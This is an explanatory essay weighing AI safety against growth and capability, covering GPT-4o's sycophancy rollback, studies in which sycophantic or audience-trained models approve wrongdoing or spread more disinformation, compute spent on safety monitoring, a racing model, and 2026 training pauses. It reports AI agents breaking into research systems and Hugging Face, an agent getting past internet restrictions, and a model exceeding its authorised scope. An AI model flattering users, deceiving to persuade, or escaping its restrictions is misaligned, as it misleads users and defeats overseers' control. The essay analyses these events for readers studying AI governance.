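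Before release, OpenAI ran its usual automated evaluations, which looked good, and an A/B test with a small number of users. The test tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and usage, and the results suggested people liked the new version. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process, so it had to choose between the testers' impressions and the evaluation and A/B test results. It went with the results and finished releasing the update on April 25.

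By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday. OpenAI published its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that week. The company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

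*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four said users in the A/B test were more likely to return each day to the new version, which employees called HH. Three said the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a discussion channel about HH's sycophancy before the release. In its second account, OpenAI said nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Both statements could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal tests, but they give different impressions of how much warning the company had.

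The A/B test seemed to show a conflict, because the more sycophantic version brought more people back. But after the release, OpenAI's most vocal users complained that the chatbot was absurdly flattering. Flattery this obvious may have been bad for growth as well as safety. The evidence isn't conclusive, because vocal users may not be typical and OpenAI didn't report in either of its accounts how return visits changed after the release or the rollback.

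OpenAI could have avoided much of the sycophancy problem with little effort. Anthropic developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, and OpenAI decided to add one to its release process after the rollback.

An A/B test might still have missed the most serious harm. OpenAI later found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07 percent of users, or about 70 people in a group of 100,000. If a safer version reduced that number by a quarter, to about 52, the test would have about a one in three chance of detecting the improvement. The same test could easily detect a loss of 1 percentage point in daily visits. A company that acts only on statistically significant results will therefore tend to notice lost growth and overlook rare harms.

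The rollback also raised a conflict with capability. OpenAI went back to a version from late March that was still too sycophantic, as its chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged at the time. Going back further would have meant losing gains in mathematics, science and coding, so among the versions OpenAI already had, the less sycophantic ones were also less capable. The gains and the added sycophancy had arrived in the same update, but OpenAI could try to train a model with only the gains, so this doesn't show that the goals are incompatible.

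### Usage targets and a safer model

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by the April update, OpenAI was paying close attention to how many people returned to ChatGPT each day or week. Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told them that return visits show ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to", and the company describes its aim as "healthy engagement".

Whether more use is healthy depends on the user. OpenAI and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. Those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, but people who were already lonely or distressed may have used it more. If heavy use causes harm, a target for daily users could conflict with safety even when each answer is acceptable.

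The investigation found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced the default model with GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford University who compared the models found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems.

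Some users complained that GPT-5 was colder and said they felt they had lost a friend. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. That month Altman announced that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and the company let customers choose a friendlier personality.

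Turley's message is good evidence that managers felt a conflict, but weak evidence that safety had caused the disappointing growth. GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many ways, and Turley also wrote that OpenAI was facing the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen. To separate these causes, OpenAI would have to compare two versions of GPT-5 that differed only in how readily they validated users.

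The complaints are weak evidence of how many customers OpenAI stood to lose. When it announced that it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026, 0.1 percent of users were still choosing that model each day, which Fortune (2026) estimated to be about 100,000 people. They were very attached to the model, but they were few compared with the 5 percent increase in daily users that Turley wanted.

A company that wants users to come back may still find it difficult to protect those most attached to its chatbot. The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* reports that Andrea Vallone, who led model policy research at OpenAI, left for Anthropic in January 2026. Two people familiar with her departure described her task of protecting these users' mental health as "impossible". Vallone did not comment.

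### Why people prefer a flattering chatbot

Outside researchers can't run experiments on ChatGPT's users, but they can recruit volunteers. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how common sycophancy was. When people described something they had done or planned to do, AI answers across 11 models approved of it 49 percent more often than human answers did. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from an online forum where people ask whether they were wrong in a dispute, choosing only posts where the community had judged the poster to be wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51 percent of these cases.

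The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute that the forum had judged to be their fault, and read an answer that either supported or criticised them. One also varied how warm the answer sounded, and the other varied whether participants thought a person or an AI had written it. In the third, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns.

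The table shows how much the sycophantic answers changed participants' average ratings, in points on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Rating | Imagined dispute, varying warmth | Imagined dispute, varying source | Real conflict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Belief that they were right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the answer | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
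| Likelihood of asking the same source again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the dispute. In an exploratory analysis, 75 percent of letters written after a critical answer contained an apology or an admission of fault, compared with 50 percent of those written after a sycophantic one. So people preferred the answers that made them less willing to make amends. Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem.

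The experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compare only two extremes. According to an earlier version of the paper, the researchers instructed the critical chatbot to treat users' actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Participants may have been avoiding condemnation as much as seeking flattery. A chatbot that listened sympathetically and then explained the other person's side might keep users coming back without making them less willing to apologise. The researchers didn't include a neutral chatbot, partly because people often took neutral answers as approval.

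However, sounding friendlier may not be enough to keep users. In the experiment that varied warmth, a warmer style had no significant effect of its own on whether people would return. That experiment used a single written answer to an imagined problem, so it can't rule out an effect over months of conversation.

Participants also said whether they intended to use the chatbot again immediately after one exchange with it, before they could find out whether its advice had worked. Someone who refuses to apologise and loses a friend might later trust the chatbot less. In the live experiment, it is also unclear how often the user was in the wrong, because the researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous conflicts. This matters because being less willing to apologise is harmful only if an apology was due.

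These results help explain why OpenAI's users rejected one flattering model while people in experiments prefer others. Participants called the sycophantic chatbot objective and fair about as often as they did the critical one. Customers are less likely to punish a company for flattery they mistake for honest advice than for absurd praise.

### Training models to win customers

Deception, like flattery, can please an audience. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) trained two open models, one Qwen and one Llama, each with about 8 billion weights, to win customers, votes and attention. Under instructions to stay truthful, the models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles.

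A third model, GPT-4o-mini, simulated an audience of 20 people with different life stories. Each person read two messages, commented on them and chose one. El and Zou then trained the writing models on the messages that most of the audience preferred. In a second method, text feedback, they also trained the models to predict the audience's comments.

Models trained with text feedback beat their untrained versions in all three tasks. Their win rates exceeded the 50 percent expected from equal models by 0.5 to 5.9 percentage points in sales, 3.0 to 4.9 in elections and 2.4 to 7.5 on social media. El and Zou used GPT-4o to check messages about 1,024 new products, candidates or articles for harmful content.

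| Messages with this content (percent) | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Populist rhetoric in elections | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour on social media | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

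Harmful content increased in nine of the ten comparisons, but most of the increases were small. The 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing reported in the abstract is Llama's increase from 2.3 to 2.6 percent, or about three more pitches in 1,024, which could easily be chance. The largest increase, in Qwen's disinformation on social media, was from about 17 posts to 49 and is much less likely to be chance.

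The abstract also combines results from different training runs. It pairs a 6.3 percent increase in sales with the 14 percent rise in deception, but the method that produced that increase in sales raised deception by only 5.7 percent. For elections, it pairs the Llama model's gain in votes with the Qwen model's increase in disinformation. Only the social media figures come from a single model and method.

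El and Zou's sales results suggest that a company could keep most of the gain without the deception, although they call the pattern a trade-off. Suppose a seller replaced every misleading pitch from the trained Llama model with one from the untrained model. The replacements would win about half the time. Even if every misleading pitch had won, replacing them would lower the average win rate by only 1.3 points, leaving at least 4.6 of the 5.9 points gained. By the same calculation, Qwen would keep at least 5.1 of its 7.5 points on social media without disinformation. Both estimates assume that the company can identify the misleading messages. GPT-4o mostly agreed with human reviewers about which messages were misleading, but the reviewers checked only 20 examples of each kind of harm. Populist rhetoric is so common in the messages that the calculation can't rule out that it produced the whole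 gain.

### How far to trust a simulated audience

The conclusion also depends on whether real people would make the same choices as GPT-4o-mini. El and Zou showed people pairs of sales pitches, one from the original Llama model and one from the model trained with text feedback, and asked which would make them more likely to buy. People chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2 percent, close to the 55.9 percent in the simulation.

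This supports the claim that the training made sales pitches more persuasive. It doesn't show that people were responding to deception, since so few of the pitches were misleading. The participants also weren't spending their own money, and there was no similar check for elections or social media.

The harms changed when El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described by age, income and other demographic facts instead of life stories. The trained models won by similar or larger margins, and populism and misrepresentation still increased on average. But the average change in election disinformation was zero, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. Models may therefore not need to spread more disinformation to win as many votes.

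A simulated customer can't receive a product, discover that its description was false and stop buying from the seller. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabricated information. The experiment has the same weakness as a short A/B test in that it rewards immediate persuasion and leaves out what people learn later.

### When customers want reliability

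If Amodei is right that businesses value reliability, making a model less sycophantic could lose its developer some consumers and gain it some businesses. A company that uses a model to check contracts, for example, loses money if the model agrees with an employee's mistake. Claude's sales can't show whether he is right, but a developer could test the claim by offering randomly chosen customers two equally capable models, one more reliable and more expensive, and recording how many buy that one.

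Workplace safety rules offer stronger evidence that safety requirements need not harm a business. Critics have long argued that these rules make firms less competitive and destroy jobs. This is hard to check by comparing inspected workplaces with others, because inspectors often go where an accident has already happened. *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) warns that such comparisons can be highly inaccurate.

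California's safety agency chose some workplaces for inspection at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) used data from 1996 to 2006 to compare changes over time at 409 of these workplaces with changes at 409 similar ones that had not had a random inspection. Injuries fell by about 9 percent after an inspection, and the cost of compensation claims fell by 26 percent. The study found no effect on employment, payroll, sales, credit ratings or firm survival.

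The comparison wasn't fully random. Levine and colleagues didn't have a list of the workplaces that were in the lottery but weren't picked, so they had to find similar ones. For this reason, the US Department of Labor's *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, a review of the study, rates its evidence of cause and effect as moderate. Finding no detectable loss also doesn't establish that there was none, which is why equivalence tests are used. Sales vary so much between firms that a small drop would be hard to see.

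The same researchers later studied a federal programme that did keep lottery records. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* describes the results for 13,251 workplaces between 2001 and 2010. Choosing a workplace for inspection reduced serious injuries by 3 percent over that year and the next three, a result that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). The study again found no significant effects on business outcomes. The benefit may have looked smaller partly because about 20 percent of the chosen workplaces never had an inspection in that period, while 24 percent of the others had one within three years. The larger study strengthens the evidence that inspections don't seriously damage businesses, but makes the size of the safety gain less certain.

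An employer saves money when fewer workers get hurt, which may offset what it spends on safety. Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspections save employers billions of dollars a year. AI companies have less financial incentive to prevent harm if it falls on users or the public and nobody can make the company pay. The inspection results are therefore most relevant to AI products whose failures cost their makers or customers money.

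### What a comparable AI study would need

There are too few leading AI developers to divide into two random groups, but many companies build chatbots and other products on the developers' models. A regulator could choose some of these companies by lottery and send them safety auditors. It should keep a list of every company in the lottery, so that researchers don't have to search for a comparison group afterwards as Levine and colleagues did. Researchers would compare all the companies chosen for an audit with all the others, whether or not each audit took place, since companies that avoid auditors may differ from the rest.

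A study of whole companies would capture some effects that an A/B test misses. If an audited company gained a better reputation or avoided a lawsuit, the benefit would appear in its revenue. But a study of companies would be less precise than a test on millions of users, so researchers would need both.

The researchers would need records of revenue, customer numbers and business closures, preferably from a source other than the companies. They would also need a count of harms that doesn't depend on how hard each company looks for them, since an audited company may report more incidents only because it monitors its product better. They would have to decide in advance how large a loss of revenue would matter and how long to follow the companies. Four years, as in the federal inspection study, would be long enough to see delayed effects, but by then most of the models would be obsolete. A study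 of one or two years, with new companies joining the lottery each year, would keep the results closer to the products people were using.

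## Compute, staff, time and competitive pressure

A/B tests and audits can begin only once there is a product to test. Much of a frontier developer's safety work happens earlier, while it is still training a model, and takes chips, staff and time that the developer could have used for something else.

Safety and capability goals can conflict in two ways here. Safety and capability work share one budget, even at a developer with no rivals. A cautious developer also falls behind if its rivals carry on. A month's delay usually involves both conflicts, so you can't tell from its length alone how much of the loss comes from each.

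### Measuring both goals in dollars

A developer needs a common unit to measure how much pursuing one goal sets back the other. One proposal, the safety tax function, measures each goal by the resources needed to reach it, such as dollars or researcher-months. A capability level of $1 billion is the capability a developer would expect to achieve by spending $1 billion on it. For each capability level C, the function gives S(C), the safety spending needed to keep a system at that level safe. The safety tax at that level is S(C)/C.

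| Total spent on capability | Safety spending needed | Safety tax |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $100 million | $5 million | 5% |
| $1 billion | $300 million | 30% |
| $10 billion | $1 billion | 10% |

A developer that always spent 10 percent as much on safety as on capability would be safe at the lowest and highest levels but $200 million short at the middle level. The highest tax along the way can therefore matter more than the final tax.

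The function also accommodates two views of safety. Some people hope to solve the problem once, as engineers did when error-correcting codes made noisy signals reliable. S(C) would then stop rising after the discovery, and the tax would shrink as capability spending grew. Others expect something like computer security, where each advance gives attackers new openings and the spending never ends. Many technologies have both a large problem that somebody solves and a smaller one that remains.

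A developer with a fixed budget B and a tax rate t can spend B/(1 + t) on capability. A budget of $1.2 billion leaves $1 billion for capability at a tax of 20 percent and about $923 million at 30 percent. Gan models compute allocation, a related choice, as an economic problem.

"Safe" has to mean some accepted level of risk, so each technology has a separate curve for each level. When engineers understand a danger well, the curves may lie close together, because a little extra redundancy makes the technology much safer. For AI they could be far apart, since nobody knows how hard the problem is. The proposal included a guess that AI's tax will peak when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent, but no one has measured any part of the curve.

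Developers' published figures can't fill that gap, because they show roughly what a company spends on safety, while the function describes what it would need to spend. A company that spends 20 percent could be wasting money or still be far from safe.

### What developers have spent

OpenAI published one of the few precise figures in August 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead of new monitoring at roughly 20 percent of the compute used for the monitored inference (running a model to produce output). The overhead varies a lot between workloads.

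That is much less than 20 percent of the company's compute. If a reinforcement learning run spends 60 percent of its compute generating attempts and 40 percent adjusting the weights, monitoring every attempt would add 12 percent to the run's compute. A company with a fixed stock of chips could then do about 11 percent fewer such runs. OpenAI also doesn't require the monitoring for all its work.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, reports that OpenAI won't bill customers for the monitoring's compute overhead, so the company must accept lower profits or do less of something else. The overhead may fall with practice, as it did for Anthropic's classifiers.

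Other costs are known less precisely. Experts told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI had probably used $4 million to $15 million of compute to investigate the break-in. OpenAI said that securing its research systems had taken substantial engineering work and brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no total.

OpenAI also moved resources from other projects to safety, according to Heath (2026) in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. The Deep View's *OpenAI slows the frontier to regain control* adds that Altman told Heath the shift involved a significant amount of both compute and researchers. OpenAI reportedly moved 5 to 10 percent of its compute to safety, but this figure doesn't show how much safety had before. A company that went from 1 to 8 percent and one that went from 20 to 27 percent would both have moved 7 points. Adding the transfer to the monitoring overhead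 could also count some compute twice, since some of the transferred chips may be doing the monitoring.

Anthropic's public figures cover staff. The company had already moved dozens of engineers from capability work, and it planned to use a six-week delay announced in November to transfer more technical employees to safety, security and alignment, according to Scripps News. It was also setting up new computing systems to protect its weights from theft. Outsiders don't know how many engineers worked on each side before, so they can't calculate what share was diverted from capability work.

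Headcount is also becoming a poorer measure of effort. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was getting 3.1 workdays of effort from AI agents for every human workday. A safety team could double its headcount and still fall behind if capability researchers received most of the agents.

### Where the restricted chips went

The same OpenAI post reports an unusually direct measurement of the conflict over resources. On August 7, OpenAI restricted work on its then-unreleased model Astra because early tests suggested it might have critical cyber capabilities. In the following week, the compute allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the fall.

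These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the computing power in these workloads, and that total use fell by only about 2 percent. Researchers found other uses for nearly all the idle chips.

So the restriction took very little computing power away from OpenAI. The company lost the difference between what the chips would have produced on Astra and what they produced elsewhere. That difference could be large, since OpenAI had presumably chosen its most valuable work first, but the allocation data don't measure it. The result also complicates the idea of a pause, because slowing one model can speed up the others. OpenAI concludes that discussions about the pace of AI should cover what happens to the chips that new controls free up.

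### An earlier promise of 20 percent

In July 2023, OpenAI promised its new Superalignment team 20 percent of the compute the company had secured by then, spread over four years. The team was to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Sources told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI never fulfilled the promise and turned down the team's requests for compute. The team published one set of experiments in December 2023, but a source said the lack of compute had held back its more ambitious ideas. Jan Leike, who co-led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

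There was no clear way to calculate how much compute OpenAI owed the team. The promise was a share of the chips the company had in 2023, so it would shrink relative to the total as OpenAI bought more. If OpenAI's compute grew tenfold, 20 percent of the original amount would be 2 percent of the new total. The 20 percent monitoring overhead doesn't show that OpenAI has finally kept its promise, because that figure is what monitoring adds to some of the company's work in 2026.

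The refused requests are better evidence of a conflict than the failure to reach the total, because someone wanted chips for safety research and managers preferred to use them for something else. But the account comes mainly from unnamed people on one side of the dispute, and it doesn't show what the managers did with the chips instead.

Later reports of a closed safety team are harder to interpret. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI closed the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models. Senior staff in other teams took over areas such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI presented the change as streamlining before a share offering, after Altman had asked employees to drop side projects and concentrate on ChatGPT. The heads of safety and ethics also left.

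The company may have spent more on safety overall even as it closed this team, since monitoring and security had grown. But a separate team can object to a launch without answering to the people who want to launch. To tell whether the closure weakened safety, we would need to know how many people did this work before and after it, and whether they could still delay a release.

### A race between two teams

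These figures don't include what a developer loses to its rivals. *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models that loss mathematically. In the model, several teams are trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins.

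The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e measures enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the leading team is ahead of its nearest rival by Δ, both know it, and the leader chooses safety s. The rival can overtake only by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ, and its payoff would then be just below s − Δ too. If it lets the leader win, its payoff is (1 − e)s. Overtaking pays when

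s − Δ > (1 − e)s, or s > Δ/e

The leader can therefore raise its safety to Δ/e without giving the rival a reason to overtake. It can take full precautions if Δ is at least e, but if the teams are level, neither takes any.

For example, let the leader's capability be 0.8, the rival's 0.7 and enmity 0.5. The leader then chooses a safety level equal to the capability gap divided by enmity, which is 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. The rival chooses 0.1, which ties the scores, and in the model's equilibrium the leader wins the tie.

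| | Winner | Chance of disaster | Leader's payoff | Rival's payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both race | Leader | 80% | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Leader takes full precautions, rival doesn't change | Rival | 90% | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Both take full precautions | Leader | 0% | 1 | 0.5 |

Adding teams raises the risk of disaster, because the leader's advantage tends to be smaller. If capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1, going from two teams to five cuts the average lead from one third to one sixth and raises the average chance of disaster from 67 to 83 percent. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found, to their surprise, that the risk grows as teams learn more about their own capabilities and each other's.

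The coordination test follows from the table. A developer's payoff is u(a, b), where a is its own level of precaution and b is its rivals', with 0 for racing and 1 for full precautions. Compared with u(0, 0), the leader's payoff is 0.15 lower if it acts alone, u(1, 0), and 0.8 higher if its rivals act too, u(1, 1). The unilateral disadvantage is u(1, 1) − u(1, 0), or 0.95 here, which is how much worse off a careful developer is when its rivals race than when they are careful too.

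In the model, precautions slow teams down even when the teams coordinate. When both teams take full precautions, the leader's score drops from 0.6 to −0.2, but its payoff doesn't change because the model assigns no value to finishing early. The model assumes that every precaution slows a team down, so it isn't evidence that real precautions do.

An agreement to be careful would also be fragile, because both teams would gain from it but the rival would gain more by breaking it. If the leader took full precautions, the rival could win with a safety level just under 0.9 and raise its payoff from 0.5 to almost 0.9.

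The outcome also depends on the order of moves. If the leader announced full precautions before the rival chose its safety level, and the rival believed the announcement, the rival could win with a safety level of almost 0.9. The leader would lose the race but receive a payoff of about 0.45, more than the 0.2 it would get from winning a reckless race. With enmity of 0.9, the leader would get only 0.09 from making the announcement, compared with 0.11 from racing. A public promise to be careful can therefore benefit a developer that mainly wants to avoid a disaster, even if it expects to be overtaken.

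### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic once promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new rule resembles the leader's strategy in the model, in which the leading team takes full precautions only if it is far enough ahead. Anthropic had evidently decided that the disadvantage of pausing alone was too great. Whether it was right depends on how quickly rivals would have taken advantage of a pause, which can't be inferred from its decision to drop the pledge.

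The clause that lets OpenAI loosen its requirements to match a less careful rival could lead companies to use each other's lapses to justify their own. But a credible threat to match can also discourage the first lapse. In the example, a rival that keeps an agreement gets a payoff of 0.5. If it breaks the agreement, it can expect almost 0.9 if the leader stays careful, but only 0.1 if the leader notices and both go back to racing.

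The threat works only if companies can see each other's precautions accurately and in time. OpenAI's clause applies after a rival has released its system, when the harm may already have happened. A false alarm could also cause companies to loosen their precautions, which the threat was supposed to prevent.

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google asked for a different remedy in an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Deep View. Fortune (2026) reports that they wanted the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier development if necessary. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the letter, and their companies endorsed it within hours. An outside enforcer solves the problem in the model because it can remove the gain from breaking an agreement.

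By endorsing the letter, the companies indicated that they expected to lose less from a shared slowdown than from slowing down alone. This is weak evidence, however, because a company could sign even if it would never slow down alone or if it expected the mechanism never to exist.

In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) goes further, writing that OpenAI will hold back scaling on its own when necessary, but that broader measures are also needed. He says the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models is the need for defences against other AI systems, but warns against letting that need become "an excuse for recklessness" (quoted in Willison, 2026). If he is right about defence, a slowdown could also set back a safety goal, particularly if some rivals or rogue systems do not slow down. Researchers would overlook this problem if they tested coordination by assuming that everyone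 does.

### What the 2026 delays reveal

Companies can promise almost anything, but a delay usually means giving something up. A delay is good evidence of a company's priorities if the company could have gone ahead and expected to gain by doing so.

| When in 2026 | Company | What it stopped or postponed | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July and August | OpenAI | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run for longer | The Hugging Face break-in and signs that Astra was dangerous |
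| August | Anthropic | Outside cyber evaluations and some higher-risk reinforcement learning | Break-ins by its own models during tests |
| September | OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | An agent got past internet restrictions during training |
| September | OpenAI | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope |
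| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model, by at least six weeks | A higher standard of safety |

OpenAI's first pause came after it discovered on July 20 that agents had compromised its research systems, and it shut down part of its training infrastructure. Carrying on might have led to more break-ins, lawsuits and investigations, so even a company that cared only about growth might have stopped. OpenAI restarted the largest run on August 28, according to its *Path to Astra*, and began releasing Astra on September 3. The pause slowed OpenAI's research, but the company still launched its flagship 16 days after announcing it.

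Anthropic's response shows how quickly a company can change its position. On August 14, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not require a pause if the company followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By early September, it had announced its own training pauses. Some people in the industry credited the employees' letter. Roon, a well-known AI commentator, suggested that next time the companies should act before any loss of control. Both companies had just discovered break-ins by their own models, so it's impossible to tell whether the letter, the rival's example or the incidents led Anthropic to pause.

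OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra may not show a conflict between safety and growth. A business that lets an agent work on its computers doesn't want the agent to exceed its instructions, so customers might have returned the product, in which case holding it back served both goals. Showing a conflict would require evidence that customers wanted the model anyway. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI does acknowledge a conflict with speed, saying that its new requirements "slow the pace of model releases".

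Any judgment of OpenAI's priorities needs to consider both these delays and the releases that went ahead. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, but it had released its predecessor when outside testers couldn't tell whether that model was safe.

### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic's November delay is better evidence, because no particular incident forced it. On November 30, Amodei announced that pretraining of the next model would start in January instead of November, to allow time to strengthen security and improve alignment. According to an Associated Press report on WPXI, he said the company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" and would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January.

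Amodei also announced a 14-day waiting period before Anthropic uses a newly trained model to research future ones. If the company finished a new model every 90 days, the newest one would be unavailable for that research about 15 percent of the time. Scripps News reports that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models, and that Amodei called the resulting delays "costly".

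Amodei called six weeks substantial, WPXI reports, because a few months at most usually separate the American companies, and they seldom lead Chinese models by more than six months to a year. Six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead, and between a ninth and a quarter of a lead of six months to a year. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, six weeks bring about as much progress as 12 weeks did the year before. These comparisons give an upper limit on how far the wait sets Anthropic back, because it can keep improving its existing models in the meantime.

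Anthropic had also warned in its prospectus that steps like this delay could make it lose ground to less careful rivals. Most of its revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, and six weeks is about a quarter of six months. If the next model arrives six weeks late, customers will spend longer comparing Anthropic's older models with its rivals' newer ones.

The warning alone is weak evidence of a conflict. Companies list many possible dangers in prospectuses partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and "could" doesn't indicate how large the loss would be. The delay adds to the evidence because it was an actual decision, made 11 days after the shares began trading. Anthropic accepted some risk to its growth without waiting for anyone else, even though its policy no longer required a company with a narrow lead to pause.

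Amodei doesn't want to keep acting alone. In the essay announcing the delay, he called for mandatory testing and for rules that would block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had also improved. Within the United States, such rules would remove much of the competitive disadvantage of delaying alone. They wouldn't bind China, and Amodei rejects a complete halt partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. By his account, some of the disadvantage would remain even if every American company cooperated.

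### Why the shares went up

Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, closing at $106.45. The company was worth around $1.3 trillion, so its shareholders gained roughly $200 billion. Someone might conclude that investors think delay costs nothing, or is even profitable.

A share price moves when investors learn something they didn't expect. Amodei had been calling for a slowdown since September, so investors may have feared a longer delay. If each week of delay lowers Anthropic's value by 1 percent and investors expected 12 weeks, the price would already have fallen by 12 percent. When they learned that the delay was only six weeks, the price would rise by about 7 percent, even though the delay had lowered the company's value by 6 percent.

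Amodei also announced several things at once. Investors may have liked his proposals for regulation, which could slow Anthropic's rivals and add costs for newcomers. If so, they were valuing a future in which others slow down too, and the price could have risen even if Anthropic would lose heavily by waiting while its rivals did not. News unrelated to the essay could also have moved the shares.

These shares were also new and volatile. The announcement came on only the seventh day of trading, and the company's value had already dropped by about a third from the $2 trillion it reached on the first day. Economists who study such announcements usually subtract the movement of similar shares and compare the remainder with the share's normal daily swings, but seven days are too few to show what those normal swings are.

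Even a careful study would measure only how much profit investors expect, and profit is a growth goal, not a capability goal. For example, Anthropic could lose six weeks of capability progress and still become more valuable if customers and regulators trusted it more.

### Caution, publicity or advantage

Sceptics read the delays differently. tbreak reports that Gina Neff, who directs a centre for technology and democracy at the University of Cambridge, described what OpenAI announced in August as "the case for safety by press release". She also questioned whether precautions that companies adopt by choice can be effective if no government supervises them. The Deep View praised the decision but noted that it was also good publicity. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, points out that OpenAI published Pachocki's call for a slowdown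 on the same day as figures showing how much AI agents were speeding up its research.

Delay can also protect companies that are already ahead. If all the leaders slow down, each can earn money from its current models for longer before paying for the next. Safety rules can also protect the leaders, because much of the compliance cost is fixed. An audit that costs $20 million is 0.1 percent of revenue for a company with sales of $20 billion, and 20 percent for one with sales of $100 million.

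These motives can coexist with real concern about safety, and a delay that improves a company's image may still prevent an accident. So it's more useful to ask what the company would do if caution, publicity and competitive advantage required different decisions.

A company that pauses mainly for safety should set the conditions for restarting in advance and keep waiting if it fails them, even when a rival launches something better. It should also give the idle chips and staff to its safety teams and let outsiders inspect the numbers before and after. If the main aim is publicity, the pause is more likely to end on schedule whatever the test results, or to cover work that was already late. The company is also likely to hold back products the public knows about while continuing research the public can't see.

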